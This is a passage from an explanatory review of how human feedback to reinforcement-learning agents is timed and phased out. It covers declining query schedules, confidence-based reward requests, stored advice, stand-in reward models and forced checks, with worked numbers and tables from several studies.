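Early advice also requires knowledge that experts may lack. Cruz and colleagues compared advisers that had learned the cleaning task in different ways. One had specialised in the shorter of two routes and earned 333 points over its own training, while another had explored both routes about equally and earned −13. Robots advised by the second learned faster and ended up with higher rewards. Beginners get into situations that the specialist had rarely seen, where its advice was little better than a guess. The comparison used only one adviser of each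 kind, so it is suggestive at best. If the result holds for people, a trainer who knows only what good performance looks like will be more useful once the agent has begun to perform well.

### How declining schedules work

Designers who control the queries can decide how much of the feedback budget to spend early. Christiano and colleagues made the query rate inversely proportional to the number of steps so far, so it fell by about half each time the number of steps doubled. They wanted a good reward model from the start, because an agent that follows an untrained one may learn a bad policy and never recover. They also wanted to save some labels for the new situations the agent would reach later.

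The rate can't be exactly proportional to 1/t, because it would be infinite at the start. A workable version sets it in proportion to

1 / (1 + k × t)

where t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and k determines how steeply the rate falls. Adding up the rate from the start to time t gives the share of the budget spent by then:

ln(1 + k × t) / ln(1 + k)

With k = 10, the share of feedback given in the first quarter is ln 3.5 / ln 11, or 52 per cent. With a uniform schedule (k = 0), it is 25 per cent.

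| k | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (uniform) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 32% | 26% | 22% | 19% |
| 10 | 52% | 22% | 15% | 11% |
| 100 | 71% | 15% | 9% | 6% |

With k = 10 and a budget of 1,000 queries, people still answer about 108 queries in the last quarter of the run. After the early part of the run, each doubling of the training time gets roughly the same number of queries. The second quarter, which doubles the time from 0.25 to 0.5, gets 22 per cent of the queries, and the whole second half gets 25 per cent. This schedule suits an agent that changes quickly at first and slowly later, but it would be poorly suited to one that made most of its progress in a sudden leap near the end, when few queries remained.

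Christiano and colleagues compared their declining schedule with one that stopped after the initial labels, which did poorly. They did not test a uniform schedule, so their results show that some late labels are necessary but not that a declining rate is better than a steady one. In the runs with human answers, the contractors followed the schedule only roughly.

### When an even schedule is front-loaded

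Many later systems collect feedback at fixed intervals, but the budget can still run out well before training ends. Ni and colleagues trained simulated robot arms for a million steps and list settings under which a program answered a batch of queries every 5,000 steps. For the door-locking task, the budget was 250 comparisons in batches of five. At that rate it lasts 250,000 steps, so all of the feedback falls in the first quarter of the run, compared with only about half under the declining schedule with k = 10.

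| Task | Comparisons | Batch size | Budget runs out after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle Press, Window Open | 250 | 10 | 125,000 steps |
| Door Lock, Window Close | 250 | 5 | 250,000 steps |
| Door Unlock | 1,000 | 20 | 250,000 steps |
| Door Open | 1,000 | 10 | 500,000 steps |

The stronger version of their method kept improving after the feedback ended. Its average success rate across the six tasks rose from 88 per cent at 500,000 steps to 97 per cent at a million. The reward model was evidently good enough by the halfway point for the robot to keep improving through practice alone. Some of Hu and colleagues' walking robots, by contrast, stopped improving when their feedback ran out. A robot learning to run may keep finding new gaits that nobody has judged, while a robot arm that can already reach the lock mostly has to become more reliable.

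Teachers can be asked late in training about behaviour recorded early. In Adikari and colleagues' method, a simulated robot first explores without feedback for 50,000 to 100,000 steps, trying to visit as many different situations as possible. Simulated teachers with conflicting goals then answer queries at regular intervals throughout training, but every clip they judge comes from that first period of exploration. Because neither the clips nor the teachers' goals change, asking all the questions right after exploration would have produced equally informative answers sooner, and spreading them out would help only if the teachers were people who needed rest.

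Even with only these old clips, the running robots earned more than 90 per cent of the reward earned by robots trained on the teachers' true goals. Adikari and colleagues didn't test clips of the robots' current behaviour, which might have worked even better.

### A declining schedule that helped only one method

Kharyal and colleagues tested a declining schedule in R4 and in several competing methods, with a program supplying the feedback. They describe the schedule in words but give no formula. Their reasons for using it resemble those of Christiano and colleagues: early ratings correct the reward model's random starting state, and longer gaps later in training give the agent time to adapt to each new version of the model, so the next batch of clips shows behaviour that has responded to the previous ratings.

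R4 combines this schedule with its own way of choosing clips. It keeps the agent's latest 50 attempts and ranks them by predicted reward. A third of the clips come from the top 30 per cent of attempts, and the rest come from the other 70 per cent. Each clip is either a random stretch of the chosen attempt or the stretch with the highest predicted reward.

Kharyal and colleagues tested what these features contribute by removing them in three simulated tasks. In two of the three, R4 did about as well without either feature. Using one was enough to maintain performance, and using both gave small but consistent gains. The competing methods did not benefit. According to the main text, the declining schedule made them worse, but according to the appendix, their performance stayed similar or got worse. The appendix shows both sets of results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

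The competing methods may also have changed in more than their schedule. The appendix text suggests that they adopted R4's way of choosing clips too, but the caption under the curves indicates that they kept their own. If they did adopt R4's, the schedule may not have caused the decline.

One possible reason for the difference is that R4 learns more from bad early behaviour. In the two-legged walking task, scores go up to 1,000. The program divided scores below 100 into eight classes for the first 40 ratings, and into only three after that. A choice among eight classes can carry three times as much information as a choice between two clips, so early queries may help R4 more than they help methods that learn from comparisons. However, the program read the classes directly from the true score, and people might not be able to rate so finely. In Kharyal and colleagues' study with eight people,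 participants chose their own scales, which had between four and twelve classes in total. They rated a fixed set of recordings, so the study did not test the schedule.

The choice of clips may matter too. PEBBLE, one of the competing methods, can pick clips of outdated behaviour. If a declining schedule leaves only a few late queries and some of them use such clips, the agent gets very little feedback on its current behaviour. R4 always uses clips of recent attempts. Clip choice can't be the whole explanation, though, because Hu and colleagues' method, QPA, also uses clips of recent behaviour.

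A more mundane explanation is that researchers had tuned the competing methods for uniform schedules. The best batch size, learning rate and number of updates after each batch all depend on when feedback arrives, so changing only the timing puts an established method at a disadvantage. A fairer test would be to tune every method separately for each schedule.

In their main comparison, Kharyal and colleagues let each competing method use its usual uniform schedule. R4 averaged 748 points on a running task, against 502 for the best competitor. That gap combines the effects of the learning method, the clips and the front-loaded schedule. R4 performed similarly without that schedule in two of three tasks, which suggests that the schedule accounts for little of the gap.

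### Who should pick the moment?

Feedback can follow a fixed schedule, but the person watching may know better when there is something worth reporting. Coroiu and colleagues compared scheduled and self-timed feedback in virtual reality. Participants sorted objects by colour at a workstation while a robot brought and removed crates, crossing paths with two other robots. They could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to judge whether the robot had kept enough distance. One group of 23 people opened the feedback panel whenever they liked, while the other group of 21 saw it after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes.

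| | Volunteered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Average judgements per person | 5.24 | 9.22 |
| Average share that was positive | 78% | 93% |

People gave fewer judgements when they had to volunteer them than when they were prompted, but more of those judgements were negative. Multiplying the averages gives about 1.2 negative judgements per person in the volunteer group and 0.6 in the prompted group.

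After the session, participants filled in a questionnaire on how safe they had felt. The volunteered judgements reflected these answers better than the prompted ones did. The estimated difference was 1.0 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9, so the advantage is probably real but could be small. There was weaker evidence that volunteered judgements also tracked how close the robot had come to hitting the participant. They were no better at tracking close passes between robots or people's sense of control.

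Coroiu and colleagues acknowledge three reasons why the prompted group was at a disadvantage. The question appeared just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have made people more generous. Some time might also have passed since the uncomfortable moment. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so people could truthfully answer that the distance had been sufficient even if the robot had alarmed them.

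The prompts didn't noticeably increase mental effort, and Coroiu and colleagues conclude that the extra judgements don't burden people. With 44 participants, the estimate was too imprecise to support that conclusion, and each person answered only about nine prompts. A training run with hundreds of queries could feel much more demanding.

The averages leave out people who volunteered no feedback. Forty-eight people completed the experiment, and Coroiu and colleagues excluded four because they had given none. That is reasonable in a study of what can be learned from feedback, but a robot can't exclude the people it works with. If it relies on volunteered feedback, it gets no explicit information about how safe the silent ones feel.

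The robot in this experiment followed the game engine's navigation software and didn't learn from anyone's judgements. The results therefore show which judgements better reflected people's feelings, but not which would have trained a better robot. Nine mostly positive answers might still teach a robot more than five mixed ones if the nine covered more situations.

The experiment also changed two things at once, because volunteers decided both when to judge and whether to judge. A further experiment could separate these by prompting another group immediately after the robot passed close to them. If their judgements matched their sense of safety as well as the volunteers' did, the advantage would come from the timing, and a system could reproduce it by choosing better moments to ask, such as when its uncertainty is high. If they didn't, the useful information would come from a person's own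 decision to give feedback, which prompting can't reproduce.

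## Agents that rely less on the teacher as training proceeds

An agent that can estimate its own uncertainty can decide when to ask for feedback instead of following a schedule fixed before training. It should then ask less often as it learns. The risk is that it stops asking when it is confident but wrong.

### Requests based on confidence

*Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting* (Satici and Roberts, 2025) presents an agent that requests a reward only where it is unsure. At each step, the agent calculates two confidence scores.

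The first score describes the policy. The agent turns the estimated value Q of each available action into a probability, then uses entropy to measure how evenly the probabilities are spread:

P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / Σ exp(Q)

H = −Σ P(a) × log₂ P(a)

Confidence is 1 − H, with H scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Four equally likely actions give a confidence of 0. If one action has a probability of 85 per cent and the other three have 5 per cent each, confidence is 0.58.

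The second score measures the confidence of the reward model, which predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward. A larger standard deviation means higher entropy, which Satici and Roberts limit to between 0 and 10 and rescale into a confidence score. With base-2 logarithms, a standard deviation of 1 gives a confidence of 0.80, and one of 100 gives 0.13.

The agent combines the two scores, c₁ and c₂, with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

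C = 2 × c₁ × c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

The agent requests the actual reward if C is 0.25 or less. With scores of 0.58 and 0.13, C is 0.21, so the agent makes the request. An ordinary average of the two scores would be 0.36, which is too high to trigger one.

The reward model learns only from the rewards the agent requested. The policy learns from every step, using the reward model's prediction when the agent did not request a reward.

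Most versions of the method also reduce confidence the longer the agent goes without an actual reward. After n steps without one, the agent multiplies its confidence C by 1 / (1 + n) in the "hyperbolic" version, or by exp(−n / 2) in the "exponential" one. Even complete confidence drops to the threshold or below after three steps, so the agent checks at least every fourth step.

### Three tasks without human trainers

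Satici and Roberts tested the method on three simulated tasks. In Key-Lock, the agent crosses a 20-by-20 grid to collect a key and open a lock while avoiding pits. In Fetch-Push, a robot arm pushes a block to a target. In Parking, a car has to reach a given space facing the right way. Each baseline was a standard algorithm that received a reward at every step. The table gives median scores and, in brackets, the number of rewards the agent needed to reach them.

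| Task | Baseline | Both scores, no forced checks | Both scores, hyperbolic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-Lock | 996 (226,000) | 997 (116,000) | 967 (123,000) |
| Fetch-Push | −9.7 (961,000) | Success rate stayed below 20% | −9.0 (216,000) |
| Parking | −5.53 (431,000) | −9.15 (27,000) | −5.51 (101,000) |

With hyperbolic checks, the agent roughly matched the baseline on all three tasks. It needed 54 per cent of the rewards in Key-Lock, 22 per cent in Fetch-Push and 23 per cent in Parking, which fits the article's summary figure of "as few as 20%". The Fetch-Push result comes from only five runs per method, compared with 25 for the other two tasks.

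The confidence scores themselves helped. In Key-Lock, an agent that used random numbers to decide when to ask needed 280,000 rewards, more than the baseline, and scored only 847. An agent that used the forced checks with a constant confidence score needed 180,000 rewards and scored 900.

All the rewards came from the environment, so they were immediate and always correct. A person who gave one judgement per second would need 28 hours to supply the 101,000 rewards for Parking. The results show that an agent can learn to do without most of a programmed reward, but the method would have to work with far fewer rewards before a human trainer could use it.

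### Blending human and programmed rewards

An agent that has both a human trainer and a programmed reward can shift from learning from the trainer to learning from the reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) credits Knox and Stone with this approach, called TAMER+RL. According to *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), TAMER+RL is meant to combine TAMER's fast start with the better final performance of ordinary reinforcement learning.

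The agent keeps two separate functions. H predicts the trainer's feedback, and Q estimates future programmed rewards. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) uses a neural network for each and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. In its simplest form, the agent takes the action with the highest total:

α_q × Q(s, a) + α_h × H(s, a)

The two weights set how much the agent relies on each source. If α_h is 0, the trainer has no influence, and if α_q is 0, the agent is an ordinary Deep TAMER agent.

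Suppose the trainer prefers action A (H = 0.9) to action B (H = 0.1). At the start, Q is 0 for both actions, so the agent follows the trainer at any positive α_h. Later it learns that A is worth 2 points and B is worth 5. With α_q = 1 and α_h = 5, A still scores higher, 6.5 to 5.5. Once α_h drops below 3.75, the agent chooses B.

The trainer's influence can shrink even if the weights stay fixed, because the differences in Q grow as the agent learns. Reducing α_h speeds up this decline and ensures that a mistaken trainer eventually loses control. Because the functions are separate, reducing α_h doesn't disturb the values the agent has learned from programmed rewards. The best way to combine the two sources was still an open question in the 2019 survey.

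### How heavily to weight a brain signal

Two studies from the same group reached different conclusions about the share of human feedback in training. Both used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic response, and a neural network estimates the probability p that this response has occurred. The studies used the estimate to train a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles.

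Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, set the human reward to 1 − p and compared weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for it. The highest weight gave the fastest learning and the best final results. They did not test a changing weight, but they suggest starting with a low one so that the robot explores, then raising it to emphasise human preferences. This is the opposite of reducing the human share as training proceeds.

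Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, centred the signal so that an uncertain estimate has little effect:

total reward = programmed reward + α × (0.5 − p)

| Weight α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

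Weights of 0.4 and above helped at first, but performance then levelled off or declined. At 0.5 the robot succeeded less often than it did without human feedback, but it also had the fewest collisions. Kim, Shin and Jang think it had become too cautious. Success rates varied so much between tests that the differences among the lower weights may be due to chance.

Training length may explain part of the disagreement. The first study stopped after 150,000 steps and the second after 250,000, so the first may have ended before a heavy weight could do harm. The programmed reward was also less useful in the first study, where robots that relied on it alone almost never succeeded. The weights may not be comparable, because the first article doesn't give a formula for the combined reward.

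A standard statistical rule suggests when the human share should rise or fall. If two independent estimates have typical errors h (human) and e (environment), and neither is biased, the best weighted average gives the human estimate a share of

e² / (e² + h²)

If h is 1 and e is 3, the human share is 90 per cent. As the agent learns from programmed rewards and e falls to 0.5, the share should drop to 20 per cent. If the trainer also tires and h doubles, it should drop to 6 per cent. But if the programmed reward is so rare that e hardly falls, the human share should stay high. On this reasoning, neither raising nor lowering the human share over time is right in general.

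Neither study can show how a trainer's fatigue affects the choice. Both replayed recordings from twelve people who had watched a different robot, so nobody watched the simulated arm learn.

### Storing and reusing advice

An agent can also keep using a trainer's early advice after the trainer stops giving it. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), the agent stores each recommended action with the state it was in when it received the advice. When the trainer gives new advice, the agent follows it. Otherwise, if the agent has stored advice for its current state, it uses that advice with a probability that starts at 80 per cent and falls by 5 per cent after each episode. The rest of the time, it follows its own policy, with some random exploration.

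If "5 per cent" means percentage points, the agent stops reusing advice after 16 episodes. If it means 5 per cent of the current probability, the agent still reuses advice 35 per cent of the time at that point.

An agent has to stop relying on advice eventually, because some of it is wrong and an agent that always obeys never tries anything better. Bignold and colleagues point out that identifying the wrong advice would require already knowing the solution, which would make learning unnecessary. Their agent therefore gradually stops using all advice, good and bad. By then, it should have learned the useful parts as part of its own policy.

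The realistic error rates come from an experiment in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022), in which twenty people trained a Mountain Car agent. People who recommended actions were right 94.9 per cent of the time and gave advice on 47 per cent of steps. People who judged actions were right only 48.5 per cent of the time and gave judgements on 27 per cent of steps. Storing judgements that are wrong more often than right could do more harm than using them once.

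With simulated trainers, stored advice substantially improved performance and reduced the number of interactions. Trainers could also give rules, such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right", which worked about as well as advice for single states and took far fewer interactions. The simulated trainers never advised on the same state twice, so their feedback would have been front-loaded.

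Exact states rarely recur in complex tasks. *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding* (Liang and Cruz, 2026) trained a neural network to summarise the last 16 states as a list of numbers. The agent looks for stored summaries that closely resemble the current one and takes the five best matches. When actions are continuous, it averages the recommended actions if they roughly agree. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, advice stored for exact states was never reused, while the new method reused advice about 120,000 times per run.

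The robot learned faster early on. When Liang and Cruz loosened the matching rule, it reused more advice and did even better at first, but unsuitable advice later kept its policy from stabilising. They suggest relying less on stored advice as training proceeds. Their advisers were trained networks whose actions had also been used to train the summarising network, so part of the early gain may come from that extra training. When 10 per cent of the advice was wrong, the method was as sensitive to errors as competing methods.

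### Working out whether anyone is watching

An agent that reduces its reliance on a trainer should be able to detect whether the trainer is still there. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' robot used this information to adjust how it explored. Without a camera or a similar signal, an agent has to infer the trainer's absence from a lack of feedback.

If an attentive trainer reacts to a share p of steps, each silent step multiplies the odds that the trainer has left by

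1 / (1 − p)

Suppose the agent initially puts the chance that the trainer is absent at 10 per cent. If the trainer normally reacts to 28 per cent of steps, ten silent steps in a row raise that chance to 75 per cent. If a satisfied trainer reacts to only 5 per cent of steps, ten silent steps raise it to 16 per cent, and it takes about 65 to reach 75 per cent. Absence therefore becomes harder to detect as the agent improves. An agent that assumes the trainer's early feedback rate still holds will mistake a satisfied trainer for an absent one.

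The agent could settle the matter by asking the teacher, but people can tire of frequent questions. The 2022 report by Bignold and colleagues describes earlier studies in which people became bored and frustrated when an agent kept asking for input, and some said they had lost track of what they were teaching.

### Stand-ins for an absent trainer

In *GUIDE*, the agent learns for the first ten minutes from the sum of the trainer's feedback f and the programmed reward. Meanwhile, a reward model Ĥ, which is a neural network, learns to predict f from the state s and action a. Its prediction Ĥ(s, a) then replaces f, so the human part of the reward doesn't suddenly drop to zero.

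The 50 trainers' agents did well in two maze tasks, where the success rate was up to 30 per cent higher than for the same learning algorithm without human feedback. But there was no comparison with agents whose human feedback simply stopped after ten minutes. The result therefore supports the whole method without showing how much the stand-in contributed. Trainers who did better on cognitive tests also produced better agents. (The published correlation of 7.522 is impossible, since a correlation can't exceed 1.)

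*Pref-GUIDE* gives better evidence about the stand-in because it starts from that study's saved agents and feedback and changes only what happens after the trainer leaves. Because the trainer's standards shift, it compares only clips scored within about five seconds of each other. Ten consecutive clips yield 45 pairs. Pairs whose scores differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale count as ties. A reward model learns from these comparisons.

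Among the 15 trainers with the best cognitive test scores, this stand-in produced better agents than the original one on all three tasks. Across all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than the original on one of the mazes. Comparing nearby scores corrects for slow drift in the scores but not for careless feedback.

A second version trains one reward model per person and lets all 50 models vote on each pair. It did best overall, and on both mazes it outperformed a detailed reward designed by experts. However, it requires feedback from 50 people, which amounts to more than eight hours for a ten-minute task. Voting also cancels only the errors that differ between people. If everyone praises the same bad habit early on, the stand-in will keep rewarding it.

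Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, trained a stand-in that corrects actions instead of scoring them. The trainer says, for example, that the robot should have moved further to the left, and a network φ learns the direction of the correction. The stand-in then adjusts each proposed action repeatedly:

new action = old action + φ(state, old action)

It stops when the changes become small or it reaches a set limit. During training it guides every second episode, but only for a fixed number of episodes. In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 labels reduced the training steps by about a third, and it took five times as many right-or-wrong labels to get the same reduction. A program supplied these labels. In a final test, the researchers gave 500 navigation labels themselves in under 40 minutes, which was enough to train a robot that crossed real obstacle courses.

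### When the agent is confidently wrong

A confidence-based agent doesn't ask the teacher for feedback when it is confident but wrong. The policy then learns from the reward model's wrong prediction, and the agent becomes even more confident. Early errors by a trainer, or by a reward model fitted to early data, can therefore persist for the rest of the run.

Satici and Roberts saw something similar when they used large reward models in Key-Lock. These models seemed to fit the early rewards too closely and became overconfident, so the agents requested too few new rewards and failed to learn the task. Smaller reward models worked better. On the other two tasks, agents without forced checks did badly even with a small reward model. In Parking they requested only 6 per cent as many rewards as the baseline, which a reader who did not check their scores could mistake for efficiency.

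Entropy is also an imperfect measure of what an agent knows. If two actions are equally good, the policy's entropy is high and the agent may ask for help it doesn't need. If the agent estimates that one action is worth 10 points more than any other, the formula gives that action a probability above 99.9 per cent, whether or not the estimate is right. A wasted move in Key-Lock loses the agent 10 points, so without rescaling, an error of that size would make the policy look certain.

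The reward model's standard deviation has a similar weakness. It estimates how much rewards vary, and a single network can give a low estimate for a situation absent from its training data. Training several networks helps because their predictions tend to differ where data are scarce.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses such disagreement to guide exploration. While the agent can still ask for comparisons, it plans its actions by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward it expects. Once the feedback budget runs out, it follows its learned policy instead. On simulated robot-arm tasks, with a program answering the queries, the method needed less practice on average than its competitors. However, the switch depends only on the budget, so the agent makes it even if it is still uncertain.

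### Checks and renewed requests

Forced checks are the most direct safeguard in these studies. In Parking, they raised the median score from −9.15 to −5.51, but the agent needed almost four times as many rewards. In Key-Lock, the agent scored slightly higher without them.

A check every fourth step would exhaust a human trainer, but much rarer checks could still find persistent errors. If an agent checks with the trainer at random on 1 per cent of steps, a mistake it repeats 100 times has a 37 per cent chance of being missed every time, and one it repeats 300 times has a 5 per cent chance. Rare mistakes would often go unnoticed, so a designer would need more frequent checks where a single error could injure someone.

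Schiavi and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach a goal without collisions, then tested renewed feedback after rotating its distance sensor by 15 degrees or moving the robot to a very different building. A program standing in for a human teacher supplied new corrections, and the researchers limited how far these could turn the robot from its original choice.

| Situation | Success rate | Collision rate |
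|---|---|---|
| Original sensor | 93% | 2% |
| Rotated sensor | 72% | 24% |
| Rotated sensor, 500 new labels | 82% | 15% |
| New building | 68% | 4% |
| New building, new labels, turns up to 60° | 65% | 8% |
| New building, new labels, turns up to 180° | 61% | 21% |

New labels recovered about half of the success lost to the sensor fault. In the new building they did not help, and with the looser limit of 180 degrees they made collisions five times as common. The program achieved 93 per cent success when it corrected the robot directly under that same limit, so the right corrections existed but the stand-in had failed to learn them. Collecting new labels is therefore not enough if the change is large, though the tighter limit on turns kept a poor stand-in from doing much damage.

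The experimenters also knew when something had changed. A robot on its own would have to detect the change, and its confidence might not fall, because a rotated scan can look like an ordinary view of a different room. A jump in collisions from 2 to 24 per cent would be a clearer reason to call the trainer back.
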